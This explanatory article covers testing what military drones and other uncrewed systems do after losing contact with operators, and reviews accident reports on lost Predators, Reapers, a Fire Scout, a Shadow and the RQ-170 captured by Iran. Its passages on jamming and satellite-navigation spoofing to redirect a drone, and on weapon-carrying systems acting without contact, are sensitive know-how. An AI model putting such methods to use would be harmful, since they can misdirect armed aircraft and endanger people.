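# Testing what autonomous military systems do after losing contact with their operators

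## What a system does when the link is cut

Uncrewed military systems are aircraft, boats, submarines and ground vehicles that carry nobody on board. An operator directs them remotely, usually over radio or satellite, while onboard software maintains their course and speed. Contact can fail for many reasons, including hills or weather that block the signal, broken equipment, travel out of range and, in war, enemy jamming. Until contact returns, the system follows instructions written beforehand or uses software to work out its own course of action, and nobody can correct it.

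Testers try to establish in advance what a system will do while it is out of contact with its operator. This is harder than testing a vehicle with an operator at the controls, who notices trouble and works around it. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls the missing operator a key challenge. It also says that when a machine acts physically without human control, responsibility for safety moves from the user to the people who designed, built and tested it.

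### Two links and the ways they fail

The command link, or uplink, carries instructions from the operator to the system. The return link, or downlink, carries the system's position, health and sensor data back to the operator.

The simplest failure is a complete loss of contact, with nothing getting through in either direction. The causes can be ordinary. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe*, a manual page for an open-source autopilot, lists a radio that loses power, a disconnected wire and an operator who switches off the ground station.

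Loss in one direction is more awkward, because the operator and the aircraft then have different evidence about what has happened. *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements* (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020) cites a notice from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) that counts the failure of either link as lost link, but the aircraft may be unable to detect the loss. Many autopilots detect trouble by timing the heartbeat, a short message that the ground station sends at regular intervals. This checks only the command link. If only the return link fails, heartbeats keep arriving and the aircraft stays in its normal mode while the operator's display freezes. *Link Loss (LTE)*, Lamprecht's draft procedure for drones flown over a mobile-phone network, lists stale telemetry and an aircraft position that has stopped updating as a warning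 sign. If only the command link fails, the operator may still receive good live video from an aircraft that no longer responds to commands.

Latency, the delay between sending a message and its arrival, causes problems even when no messages are lost. An aircraft flying at 200 knots covers about 200 meters in two seconds, so a steering correction that arrives two seconds late was meant for a position the aircraft has already left.

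Intermittency, the repeated loss and recovery of a link, can prevent a timer from ever expiring. If a link drops for 50 seconds of every minute, each recovery resets a 60-second timer before it runs out, even though the operator has contact for only a sixth of the flight.

Messages that arrive on time don't always mean the operator is still in contact. A ground program can freeze while another part of the same computer keeps sending heartbeats. *Heartbeat Watchdog*, from the developers of MAVSDK, a software library for controlling drones, describes a remedy in which the library sends heartbeats only while the control program keeps reporting that it is healthy. This guards against a program that has stopped working, but not against an enemy who forges or replays valid-looking heartbeats, which a timer that counts arrivals would treat as contact.

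### From the first missed message to the end of the event

Sakakeeny, Thipphavong and colleagues, in *Initial Assessment of Lost Command and Control Link Procedures*, compare losing a link to a phone call on a train entering a tunnel. The sound breaks up into fragments of speech and eventually the call drops, but it is hard to say exactly when it became useless. A lost-link procedure uses a timer to define when the link is lost.

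The FAA advisory committee report *Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) in Controlled Airspace Aviation Rulemaking Committee (ARC)* (2019) reprints definitions of the operating states that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations body for aviation, drafted in 2017. In the nominal state, the link is good enough for the pilot to manage the flight safely and in time. When the link becomes too poor for that, the aircraft enters a decision state and a timer runs. If the link recovers before the timer expires, the episode counts only as an interruption, meaning that the link was unavailable, discontinuous, too slow or lacking in integrity. If the timer expires, the system declares lost link and begins maneuvers that its operator has programmed and agreed with air traffic control.

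After the declaration, the aircraft changes its transponder code to 7400 to alert controllers to the lost link. In the scheme that Sakakeeny and colleagues use, it then generally continues along its current route for a set period, so that controllers can move other traffic out of the way. It then starts the second part of the procedure, which may be a diversion, a hold or more of the same route. If the link comes back, the pilot and controller have to agree how the aircraft rejoins its plan, and the event ends when normal operations resume. Otherwise, the procedure has to bring the aircraft to a final state without the pilot's input.

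The choice of fallback mode, the operating state that replaces the normal one, can depend on more than whether the link is lost. In trials that the US military ran with the FAA from 2012 to 2015, the stored plan for a lost link changed with the phase of flight, and the remote pilot switched it at marked points on the route. If the pilot loses contact just before one of these points, the aircraft still has the previous phase's plan. When failures coincide, PX4, another open-source autopilot, takes the more severe action, according to its manual, *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration*. If one failure calls for a return and another for a landing, the drone lands.

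ArduPilot's manuals show that a failsafe may not start when there is no link, and that its effects may continue after the link returns. According to *Rover Failsafes*, the heartbeat check on ground vehicles stays inactive if no ground station has ever connected. A robot started under jamming would therefore have no lost-link protection from this check, whatever its settings. According to *Plane Failsafe Function*, an airplane that regains its radio signal reports that the failsafe has cleared but does not return to its earlier flight mode. It keeps flying home until someone commands it to do something else, and the rules on restoring authority need to cover who may give that command.

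### What the timer costs

An aircraft flying at 200 knots with a 60-second timer travels about 3.3 nautical miles between losing contact and declaring lost link. Sixty seconds is a realistic setting, and is the default for a commercial drone covered in DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*. Settings vary widely. A 2020 ICAO working paper proposed 30 seconds within 30 nautical miles of the departure or arrival airport and 240 seconds elsewhere, while ArduPilot's default for ground and underwater vehicles is 5 seconds.

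Shortening the timer reduces the blind distance, but it also makes the system declare the link lost during more harmless dropouts. As a simple model, suppose a flight has 20 dropouts that would all end on their own, with exponentially distributed durations averaging 10 seconds. The expected number that outlast a timer of *T* seconds is then 20 × e^(−*T*/10).

| Timer | Distance flown at 200 knots | False declarations per flight |
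|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.3 nautical miles | 12 |
| 15 s | 0.8 nautical miles | 4.5 |
| 30 s | 1.7 nautical miles | 1 |
| 60 s | 3.3 nautical miles | 0.05 |

The model makes long timers look better than they are, because a ridge or a jammer can produce many long gaps in a row. The direction of the trade-off is still clear, though. False declarations waste flights, and they can also lead operators to turn the failsafe off. In *Failsafe Changes*, a thread on ArduPilot's user forum, a drone owner complains of constant lost-link declarations while live data was still reaching his screen. The person who replied suggested that the timeout might be too short for his radio and advised him to disable the failsafe for now.

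How long a system can safely wait depends on what it does in the meantime. A manually flown drone keeps following the last stick position it received, so PX4 recommends a short timeout for manual flight. After the timeout, PX4 adds a second delay, in which the drone holds and waits for the signal to return before taking more drastic action. Operators can lengthen this delay for long-range flights with patchy contact. Holding works well for a drone that can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle and needs room to do so.

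Air traffic controllers want the aircraft to wait longer still. In a simulator study, Thompson and colleagues varied how long controllers had between learning the route of an aircraft that had lost its link and the aircraft's first turn. When they had two minutes, many had not finished entering the new route before the aircraft turned. The team recommends at least four minutes, during which an aircraft flying at 200 knots would travel another 13 nautical miles in a straight line.

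An earlier model supports this. Dean, Lubkowski and colleagues (2012), in *Unmanned Aircraft System Loss of Link Procedure Evaluation Methodology*, fitted a Weibull distribution to the times that controllers in one simulation took to notice a lost-link signal. The distribution has shape 1.14, scale 56.7 seconds and a 3-second offset, so the chance that a controller has still not noticed after *t* seconds is exp(−((*t* − 3)/56.7)^1.14). That chance is 37% at one minute and under 3% at three minutes, when the sample procedure began its first maneuver.

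This applies to peacetime airspace, where predictability is desirable. Over hostile territory, a drone that keeps flying straight for four minutes and then flies home along a fixed route is just as predictable to the people trying to shoot it down.

### Hold, return, continue, land, stop or abort

Holding gives the link time to recover. It suits a short technical fault but not jamming, because a drone circling inside the jammed area may stay there until it runs out of fuel. In the US trials, aircraft that could not land themselves flew to a hold point away from other traffic and stayed there until someone fixed the problem. Those with automatic landing waited for a set time and then landed. The hold points worked well with few aircraft, but the FAA's advisers saw possible trouble near busy airports, where several drones might need to hold at once. A boat has to work against wind and current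 to hold position, which takes power and a good position fix.

DeltaQuad's drone and ArduPilot's airplanes return home by default. This works only if the way back is clear and home has not moved, as it will have for a drone that took off from a moving ship. Lamprecht's procedure opens with a warning that an automated return, with no pilot in control, may damage the aircraft or significantly harm people, property or critical infrastructure. A ground robot's route back may be blocked, for example by a truck across a road that was open on the way out. In combat, a returning vehicle can also lead an observer to the launch site.

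Continuing the mission is often the least disruptive choice. RTCA, a US standards body, recommends in its DO-400 guidance that arriving civil drones fly to the last point that controllers cleared, proceed to the published approach, and land. This guidance becomes official only if the FAA formally adopts it, according to Unmanned Airspace's *RTCA publishes new guidance for UAS*. Some autopilots continue by default. PX4's *Safety Configuration (Failsafes)* describes a default setting that ignores the loss of the manual-control radio while the drone is flying a stored mission. Continuing is reasonable for a mapping flight but dangerous when the plan depended on facts that may have changed, such as the position of friendly troops. It is most dangerous when the stored mission includes the use of a weapon.

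Landing or ditching in water immediately limits how far an aircraft can stray, but it comes down on whatever is below, which may be a motorway or an enemy position. The rough equivalent for an underwater vehicle is surfacing, which may restore the radio link but also puts the vehicle in view and in the path of ships.

Ground robots and boats can stop when they lose contact, but an airplane cannot. Stopping is probably the safest option for a slow robot in an empty field. On a narrow road, the same robot would block everything behind it, and in a contested area it would be easy to capture. A boat that cuts its engine still drifts, covering 12 nautical miles in six hours in a two-knot current.

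A munition that loses its link and breaks off its dive needs enough height and fuel to climb away, and somewhere to come down with its warhead on board. Aborting is most dangerous late in the approach, when the remaining places to divert to may be worse than the target. If the munition continues instead, it strikes on the basis of the last confirmed information, which is most dangerous when people can move into the target area after the operator last saw it. Designers have to set the point of no return in advance, and testers have to check what the munition does when the link is cut before that point and after it.

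### Fixed procedures and software that replans

Everything described so far could run as a fixed procedure, in which the same conditions always produce the same action. An engineer can draw such a procedure as a flowchart and, if it has few branches, test every one. PX4's developers offer a simulation in which users can try combinations of failures.

Replanning software, unlike a fixed route, uses sensor data to compute a new course of action, perhaps a detour around a storm or a different landing site. Sakakeeny and colleagues want a lost-link procedure to be predictable to others, work across varied situations, and land the aircraft safely even when conditions such as the weather change unexpectedly. A fixed route is predictable but may take the aircraft into the storm. Replanning improves the aircraft's odds of survival but makes its behavior harder to predict. A system can also combine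 the two. For example, a drone on a fixed lost-link route may carry collision-avoidance software that steers it off that route without operator approval.

The difference is large for testers, who cannot list every route a planner might produce and can only sample them. The Defense Department's guidebook warns that opaque software components lead to unknown performance in untested scenarios. It does not cover automatic systems without complex rules, so it leaves out a system that only waits for a timer to run out and then flies home, even though that system may be just as cut off from its operators.

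### Intended bounds and what a test must answer

Intended bounds are the limits on place, time, action and target that a system is meant to stay within. The most familiar example is a geofence, which limits place. In PX4, a basic geofence is a virtual cylinder around the home position, and the vehicle takes a chosen action if it leaves the cylinder. A bound on time might require a patrol boat to return or shut down within six hours, a bound on action might forbid a drone to release anything while out of contact, and a bound on target might restrict a munition to radar sites of one type.

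A system can follow its procedure and still violate its bounds, or the reverse. For example, a drone that returns home exactly as programmed may cross a border on the way. Testers also need the bounds in writing before they can test against them, but according to the guidebook, requirements for autonomous behavior are often incomplete, inconsistent or untestable.

A test of behavior without contact therefore has to check whether the system detects the loss, chooses the right behavior, and stays within its bounds until contact returns or the mission ends.

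A system can detect that it has lost contact and still not respond as its operator intended. In *GCS Failsafe does not work (for me)*, another thread on the ArduPilot forum, a user describes a small home-made test in which he flew a drone from an onboard computer and then killed the controlling program, so that the heartbeats stopped. He expected the drone to fly home, but it stopped in mid-air and loitered. He brought it back by hand and then could not take off again, which he attributed to the failsafe. If he was right, the autopilot had detected the loss but did not do what he had asked. A tester who recorded only whether the failsafe triggered, or only whether the drone stayed inside a geofence, would have passed it.

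Tests of detection need to include both real losses, which the system should declare, and brief dropouts, which it should tolerate. Tests of the system's choice of behavior need to cover each phase of a mission and cases where other failures are present. Checking that the system stays within bounds takes the longest, because a drone that behaves well for the first ten minutes without contact may still run low on fuel in the second hour. The check also needs to continue after the first message gets through. ArduPilot's airplane, for example, is still flying home at that point, and no operator has yet taken charge of it.

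## Accident investigations of drones that lost contact

Accident investigation reports contain the most detailed public accounts of drones that lost contact and failed to return. When the US Air Force loses a large drone, it usually convenes an accident investigation board. The board collects the facts, and its president, an officer, gives an opinion on the cause. Many of the published reports concern the MQ-1 Predator and the larger MQ-9 Reaper, armed propeller aircraft that crews can fly by satellite from bases in the United States. Both aircraft store a route, which the Air Force calls the emergency mission, to fly if they lose contact with their crews.

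### What a board has to work with

When the return link fails, the flight record on the ground also stops, often just before the part investigators most need. Investigators still have the data from before the failure, the maintenance and training records, the crew's account and, if anyone can reach the crash site, the wreckage.

Investigators can sometimes learn a lot from the last transmission. A Predator that crashed on 22 June 2015 sent a final message showing an uncontrolled turn, an engine at zero revolutions per minute and a data-loss warning. The U.S. Air Force board president, citing a rapid fall in fuel pressure, concluded that leaking fuel had caught fire and damaged the electrical system, the data link and the flight controls. Investigators can also get more data if the crew regains the link. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Abbreviated Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report*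 on a Reaper accident of 12 December 2014, the crew did so, and the new telemetry showed that the aircraft's starter-generator had failed.

A board's conclusions also depend on the standard of proof it applies. A Predator crashed on 18 September 2012, soon after its satellite link failed. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cause of Predator Crash Remains a Mystery*, the board president suspected a catastrophic loss of power but had too little wreckage to establish the cause by "clear and convincing evidence". Boards that examined accidents in 2015, 2016, 2017 and 2023 applied a lower standard, the preponderance of the evidence, which requires only that a cause be more likely than not. Under that standard, a board could identify a probable cause from wreckage that would be insufficient under the higher one.

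The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* on a 2011 Reaper accident in the Seychelles includes a notice that US law bars the use of the board president's opinion as evidence in civil or criminal cases.

A stated cause may also explain very little. Aviation Today's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* (2019) reports that a crew lost contact with a Predator on 4 September 2017, about 16 hours into its mission, and that nobody found the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force board president gave the cause as a lost link that the crew could not re-establish "for unknown reasons". That describes what the crew experienced but doesn't explain why the aircraft failed to return, when its emergency mission should have brought it back with or without a link.

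### Aircraft that could no longer fly

In several accidents, other systems failed along with the link. A Predator carrying a Hellfire missile lost its return link on 20 April 2009, and its crew could not restore the link. Searchers found the wreckage the next day, downwind of the last reported position. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009), the board president blamed a catastrophic electrical failure, most likely from a short circuit along the 28-volt power lines. The wreckage was too badly damaged for him to determine the exact location.

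Predators had failed in a similar way before. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a short circuit brought down another Predator near Balad, Iraq, on 1 August 2008 by disturbing the power to its primary control module, the flight computer. The board investigating that crash narrowed the source to an alternator, its cable or its regulator, but could not determine which.

The flight computer was also suspected in a Predator crash on 21 August 2017. Air Force Times' *That second Predator crash in four days back in 2017* (2019) attributed the accident to signal loss and said the aircraft never attempted its emergency mission. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's combat drones, reported that the manufacturer had examined the wreckage and concluded that the primary control module had most likely failed. A flight computer failure would explain both the signal loss and the missing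 emergency mission. This aircraft would have passed a test that cut only the radio, because its flight computer would still have been running.

The Predator that disappeared on 13 May 2009, about three weeks after the April crash, is much harder to classify. It also lost its return link, the crew could not restore the link, and nobody found a crash site. Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report* (2009) gives the cause as undetermined, although the board president had enough evidence to rule out weather, icing, the crew's performance and qualifications, lack of fuel and maintenance problems. These facts are consistent with an electrical failure like the one in April, but also with a working aircraft following a bad emergency mission into a mountainside. Without wreckage or a radar track, the board could not establish whether the Predator fell at once or kept flying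 for hours.

### Procedures that were corrupted, out of date or wrong for the moment

A working aircraft can still crash if its stored instructions are bad. On 7 January 2016, a Predator's flight computer developed a fault, and warnings appeared. The aircraft automatically loaded an emergency mission, but the faulty code probably corrupted it. The computer then reset and the link failed. According to the U.S. Air Force report, the Predator declared lost link and followed its instructions toward a waypoint and altitude that nobody had planned. It pitched up and down and gradually descended until it hit the ground.

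A Reaper that crashed on 6 May 2017 had sound but outdated emergency instructions. Two crews usually fly a Reaper. One controls it by satellite from far away during the mission, and another near the airfield takes over to land it by line-of-sight radio. After the handover, the landing crew has to send the aircraft a new emergency mission. The landing pilot tried, but the upload failed. Before landing, he also switched off a modem, as he was allowed to do, which cut the remaining link to the distant crew.

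On final approach, another Reaper transmitting at high power on the ground drowned out the return link. The crew could no longer see what their aircraft was doing, although it could still receive their commands. About a minute later they switched off the command link, as their emergency procedures required, which made the aircraft declare lost link. The U.S. Air Force board found that the Reaper then flew the last emergency mission it had received, which the distant crew had sent for an earlier part of the flight. The press summary, Air Force Times' *Air Force investigation finds Reaper crashed after signal lost* (2018), begins with the lost signal, but the aircraft already had the wrong plan because an upload had failed.

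A lost-link procedure that works in the air can also be dangerous on a runway. On 24 September 2020, a Reaper had just landed at Ali Al Salem Air Base in Kuwait when a crew from another unit tried to launch a second Reaper on the same radio frequency. The landing aircraft lost its uplink and began an uncontrolled left turn. According to Air Combat Command's *MQ-9A Accident Investigation Report Released* (2021), its built-in lost-link procedure then acted on the engine while the aircraft was still rolling. The aircraft left the runway and suffered catastrophic damage. In both this accident and the May 2017 loss, the interference came from another American drone at the same airfield, not from enemy jamming.

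### Procedures that started and then went wrong

sUAS News' *Multiple navigation system malfunctions caused drone crash in Lake Ontario* (2014) describes a Reaper whose lost-link procedure began well. About two hours into a training flight, its satellite positioning and another navigation system developed faults. The crew was trying to bring it back when the link failed, and the autopilot turned for home along a route that avoided towns and obstructions. While a second crew tried to connect, the navigation failed again. Seconds later the aircraft began an automatic right turn, rolled upside down and entered a flat spin.

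The MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter, had a timing fault. On 2 August 2010, its operators at Patuxent River, Maryland, lost contact with it about 75 minutes into a test flight. It should have returned to base but veered northwest, according to FlightGlobal's *Fire Scout restrictions after lost link* (2010), and entered restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy captain said it flew 23 miles after veering. The Navy told CBS News that it was still about 40 miles from the city (*Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace*). Commanders considered shooting it down, according to Agence France-Presse's *US weighed shooting down runaway robotic helicopter* (2010). The operators then moved to a second control station, regained the link and landed it at a nearby airfield.

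The Navy blamed a software anomaly but did not publish the details. The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on reporting by Aviation Week, gives a plausible explanation. A command apparently reached the Fire Scout helicopter just as it was about to start its lost-link routine, and the software dropped the routine. The helicopter had detected the loss of contact, because it was transmitting a lost-communications code to air traffic controllers.

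In its fiscal 2009 assessment, *VTUAV (Fire Scout)*, the Pentagon's test office had already called the helicopter's main command link unreliable and asked the Navy to correct software deficiencies. Finding that a link often drops is useful, but it doesn't show what the software will do if a command arrives during the drop.

In a more recent accident, the aircraft followed its procedure but the crew mishandled what came next. A Reaper landing at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada on 22 August 2023 lost its uplink as it touched down and automatically began a go-around, the climb away from a failed landing. The U.S. Air Force board found that the pilot had not carried out the go-around procedure and that the sensor operator had not checked the throttle and pitch settings. The aircraft stalled, and the pilot made the stall worse by over-controlling, so his commands must have been reaching the aircraft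 again by then. The board also cited a missed warning and a poor environment for the data link. Operator error and lost communications also combined in the 2006 crash of a border-patrol drone near Nogales, Arizona.

### The Reaper that flew toward Tajikistan

On 13 September 2009 the U.S. Air Force shot down one of its own Reaper drones over Afghanistan. The five-paragraph official statement, U.S. Air Forces Central's *Reaper Crashes in Afghanistan* (2009), says the crew lost "positive control" during a combat mission and the aircraft stayed on a course that would have taken it out of Afghan airspace. A manned aircraft "took proactive measures", and the Reaper hit a mountainside in a remote part of northern Afghanistan at about 5:30 in the morning. The Air Force had no reports of civilian injuries and said it would convene a board to investigate.

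Smithsonian magazine's *Robot airplane goes AWOL, gets shot down* reports that an F-15E fighter used a Sidewinder missile, and quotes a spokesman, Frank Hartnett, as saying that the order to shoot the drone down came only after the Air Force had exhausted all other options. Harwood's *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* reports that Hartnett declined to speculate about the cause but called the incident the first Reaper crash due to loss of control.

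Ten months later, Chivers, Gall and colleagues gave a fuller account in *View Is Bleaker Than Official Portrayal of War in Afghanistan*, a New York Times article based on military documents that WikiLeaks had released. They wrote that the Reaper had lost its satellite link and was heading for Tajikistan with missiles and bombs, and that its pilot had repeatedly tried to regain control. After the Sidewinder destroyed its engine, the link suddenly came back, and controllers steered the aircraft into the mountainside.

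The 2009 statement does not mention the link's return, so that detail depends on the leaked documents and the newspaper's reading of them. Later retellings add little. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-15E Helped Bring Down Errant MQ-9* repeats the newspaper's account, while the Daily Herald's reprint of a 2014 Washington Post investigation attributes the shooting to several fighter jets.

None of these accounts explains why the Reaper did not turn back. The Air Force appears never to have published the board's report. The Register wrote in 2010 that the aircraft had failed to follow its safety protocols, but gave no source. Popular Science's *Air Force Shoots Down Runaway Drone Over Afghanistan* (2009) reports that Predator pilots at the time had to keep updating the pattern that their aircraft would fly after losing the link. If Reaper crews did the same, a missed or failed update could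 have left the aircraft with an old route.

The aircraft could fly, since it held a course until the missile hit it. If the leaked account is right, its radio also still worked at the end. It may therefore have carried a bad emergency mission, failed to follow a good one, or never declared lost link. The accidents of 2016 and May 2017 show that a bad emergency mission is a realistic explanation, but there is no public evidence that this aircraft carried one.

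### The Shadow that reached Colorado

On 31 January 2017, soldiers at Fort Huachuca, Arizona, launched an RQ-7 Shadow, a 450-pound Army surveillance drone, and lost contact with it almost immediately. They searched nearby, and the Army concluded that it had probably crashed and disintegrated. Nine days later a hiker found it in a tree west of Denver with a wing missing, according to Army Times' *Army drone that vanished on Arizona flight found in Colorado*.

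The best evidence about its flight came from outside the Army. Stars and Stripes' *Questions hover over Army drone's 630-mile odyssey across western US* describes radar data from the Civil Air Patrol, a volunteer organization that helps locate missing aircraft. The Shadow flew east into New Mexico, then made a sharp 90-degree turn north. Radar lost it in the mountains near the Colorado border after it had flown about 400 miles in 5 hours 10 minutes, an average of 77 miles per hour. At that speed, the remaining 232 miles would have taken another three hours, for a total just inside the Shadow's nine-hour endurance, so it probably flew until its fuel was nearly gone.

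The Shadow's software could send it back to its launch point after a lost link, but this one did not return. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who worked on policy for uncrewed systems, told the newspaper that it had probably kept flying in the direction it was last pointed. The sharp turn in New Mexico doesn't fit that explanation well, unless something commanded the turn. The Army appears not to have published a finding, so nobody outside it can tell whether the software failed to detect the lost link, had no usable return point so soon after launch, or failed during the return.

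### Sorting the accidents by cause and by test

The table sorts the accidents by what most likely went wrong and gives a test that might have exposed each fault.

| Accident | Most likely failure | Test that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Predators, April 2009 and August 2017 | Could no longer fly | Short the power lines or stop the flight computer, and see whether a backup can still fly the aircraft |
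| Predator, June 2015 | Could no longer fly | Leak and fire tests of the engine compartment; a link test would not help |
| Predator, January 2016 | No valid procedure: corrupted mission | Reset the flight computer after a faulty mission load, then cut the link |
| Reaper, May 2017 | No valid procedure: outdated mission | Block the upload after a handover, then cut the link on approach |
| Reaper, Kuwait, 2020 | No valid procedure for the landing roll | Cut the uplink at several speeds on the runway |
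| Reaper, Lake Ontario | Procedure executed wrongly | Cut the link while the navigation sensors are failing |
| Fire Scout, 2010 | Procedure executed wrongly | Send commands throughout the switch to the lost-link routine |
| Reaper, Creech, 2023 | Procedure ran, crew mishandled the recovery | Restore the link during a simulated go-around with a real crew |
| Reaper, September 2009 | Unresolved, but could fly | Cut the link near a border with old, missing and current missions on board |
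| Shadow, 2017 | Unresolved, but could fly | Cut the link seconds after launch |
| Predators, September 2012, May 2009 and September 2017 | Unresolved | None that the evidence points to |

None of these accidents is a confirmed case of an aircraft failing to detect that it had lost its command link. Detection may be reliable, but a failure to detect a lost link is also the hardest failure to prove afterward. Investigators would need to know what the onboard software was doing after the telemetry stopped, and that information is usually lost with the aircraft.

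Most of these tests combine a lost link with another event, such as a failed upload, a computer reset or a badly timed command. A test that only switched off the radio in level flight would probably have missed the underlying faults.

Timing faults are especially easy to miss. In an invented example, a command can cancel a lost-link routine only if it arrives within a particular half-second, and commands arrive at random about once a minute. The chance that any one link loss exposes the fault is 1 − e^(−0.5/60), or about 0.8%. Testers who cut the link at random would need about 360 trials for a 95% chance of seeing the fault at least once. If they knew roughly where the half-second was and aimed commands at it, they might need only a few. A helicopter type could therefore still have such a fault after roughly 1,000 flight hours.

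### Why the reports cannot give a failure rate

One well-documented accident proves that a failure can happen. To estimate how often it happens, investigators also need to know how many drones lost the link and came home safely, and those flights don't produce accident reports. The Register called link losses routine and seldom serious. Ten lost-link accidents would mean a failure rate of 10% if there were 100 link losses, and 0.1% if there were 10,000.

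The accidents made public are also an unrepresentative sample. The Air Force usually convenes an investigation board for an accident involving an expensive drone. Chivers and colleagues found that troops in Afghanistan had also lost many five-pound surveillance drones, but those losses are unlikely to have been investigated as closely. Combat losses, such as the RQ-170 stealth drone that Iran acquired in 2011, may be disputed for years.

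Even published reports arrive late. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Predator drone after hard landing in Middle East*, describes a Reaper crash in August 2025 that went unreported until the Air Force released the board's findings a year later. A damaged wire had shut down the fuel system, but the crew still had enough of a link to guide the unpowered aircraft for nearly ten minutes. A lost-link accident from 2026 could easily still be under investigation.

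Official categories make it harder to count accidents caused by faulty lost-link software. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* sorts accidents into materiel, environmental and human causes, and attributes most drone accidents to materiel failure. That category could include both a dead engine and a faulty return routine, though only the routine is part of the lost-link software. Counting every accident in which the link failed would overstate the total, because it would include Predators that lost electrical power and would have crashed anyway.

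Past accidents may also stop being a guide to future failures once engineers fix the fault. The Fire Scout flew again on 10 October 2010 with updated software and new operating restrictions, according to FlightGlobal. Its earlier record could not show how often the new version would fail.

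## Disputed losses in combat and over hostile territory

Drone losses in enemy territory are harder to investigate than accidents, where a board can question its own crew and read its own maintenance records. The enemy has the wreckage, the owner keeps the records secret, and both sides have reasons to mislead. Public accounts of these losses come mostly from anonymous officials, state television and amateur video.

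### The American drone that Iran captured

On 4 December 2011, Iran claimed to have shot down a Lockheed Martin RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy surveillance drone, near its eastern border. Four days later, Iranian television showed an almost intact airframe, according to the aviation news outlet AIN (2011). By then, Iran had changed its story, and state television claimed that the military had taken over the drone's controls, The World (2016) reported.

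The American account changed too. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan, ISAF (2011), said the aircraft might be one that its operators "lost control" of over western Afghanistan late the previous week. Within two weeks, anonymous officials had confirmed to Reuters that the drone was on a CIA mission over Iran (*Pilot error may have caused Iran drone crash*, 2011). The date is also uncertain, since officials quoted in Government Executive's *Officials* (2011) said they lost contact on Tuesday, 29 November, rather than late in the week.

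The most detailed Iranian version comes from one anonymous engineer, interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He said that Iranian specialists jammed the drone's communications, which forced it onto autopilot, and then fed it false satellite-navigation signals. The drone calculated that it was at its home base in Afghanistan and landed near Kashmar, about 140 miles inside Iran. The landing site's altitude differed from the base's by a few meters, he said, and the mismatch damaged the drone's underside, which Iran hid behind banners when it showed the drone on television.

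American officials blamed a malfunction. According to Dawn, they initially reasoned that the drone would fly back to base by itself if it lost its link, so its failure to return pointed to a fault. Loren Thompson, the analyst who described this feature, was also a consultant for Lockheed. The officials' argument works only if nobody had given the drone false information about where its base was. In the engineer's account, the drone fails to return even though all its equipment is working.

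Thompson expected the Iranians to have only "a pile of wreckage", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Drone that crashed in Iran may give away U.S. secrets*. After the video appeared, officials told ABC News that the drone had glided into Iran and had not landed intact. A glide is possible, since a drone that lost power at 50,000 feet over the border would have to travel about 15 feet forward for every foot it fell to reach Kashmar, roughly what an airliner can do with its engines off. According to an NBC report repeated in Ynet's *Drone that crashed in Iran was on CIA mission*, the drone instead veered off course and flew deep into Iran until it ran out of fuel.

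Officials who spoke to Reuters suspected a combination of pilot error and mechanical failure. They said the drone broke into several large pieces, which Iran reassembled for display. A source told Reuters the operators could have destroyed the drone by crashing it while it was still at high altitude. If so, the drone must still have been receiving some commands after the trouble began, which is hard to reconcile with a sudden and total loss of contact.

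A former intelligence official told Fox News that a ten-week CIA review had found that one of the drone's three main data streams probably started sending bad information to the operator, who may have landed the drone by accident. Although the reviewers could not reproduce the fault, a congressional official insisted that the problem was American and that Iran had not interfered.

### What each account requires of the lost-link procedure

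Experts disagreed about what the Sentinel was programmed to do after losing its link. Peter Singer, who has written about drones in war, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2011) that it would circle or land rather than fly home. If he was right, its failure to return is not evidence of a malfunction, and the Iranian engineer's account is harder to believe because it depends on redirecting a flight home.

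| Account | Detecting the lost link | Lost-link procedure | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamming and false navigation signals | Worked | Worked, but with a false position | No check rejected the false position |
| Loss of power, then a glide | May have worked | Could not bring the drone home | Engine or electrical failure |
| Off course until the fuel ran out | Unknown | Failed, or followed a bad route | Navigation, software or stored route |
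| Lost link, then a programmed landing | Worked | Worked | The procedure did not suit hostile territory |
| Operator landed it because of bad data | Not needed while commands got through | Did not start, or started too late | The return link carried false data |

A test that only cut the link might have exposed the third and fourth problems. It would have missed the first, because the drone would have had its correct position and flown home normally. It would also have missed the last, because the link was working but delivering wrong data.

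### What engineers thought Iran could do

Missy Cummings, an engineer who studies how people control drones, told The World that hacking a drone's controls was technically possible but "really unlikely in this case". But the Iranian engineer did not claim to have hacked the controls. Encryption stops an enemy from forging commands, though genuine commands may still not get through.

The navigation claim is harder to assess. Military satellite-navigation signals are encrypted. In UAS Vision's *Experts Sceptical About Iran’s GPS Hack Claim on RQ-170*, the satellite expert John Pike compares the idea that Iran cracked the encryption to the plot of a television film. WIRED's *Iran’s Alleged Drone Hack* (2011) judged the claim plausible but the attack much harder to carry out than Iran suggested. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist, was more willing to believe the claim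 and told The Christian Science Monitor that changing a drone's course this way was "certainly possible".

A test in June 2012 provided some direct evidence. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas described it at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing, published as *Using Unmanned Aerial Systems (UAS) Within the Homeland* (2012). His team broadcast false signals from half a mile away to a small civil helicopter drone hovering 50 feet above a test range. The drone calculated that it was rising and dived to compensate, until a safety pilot took over about 10 feet from the ground. A standard check for inconsistent satellite signals did not help because the false signals agreed with each other.

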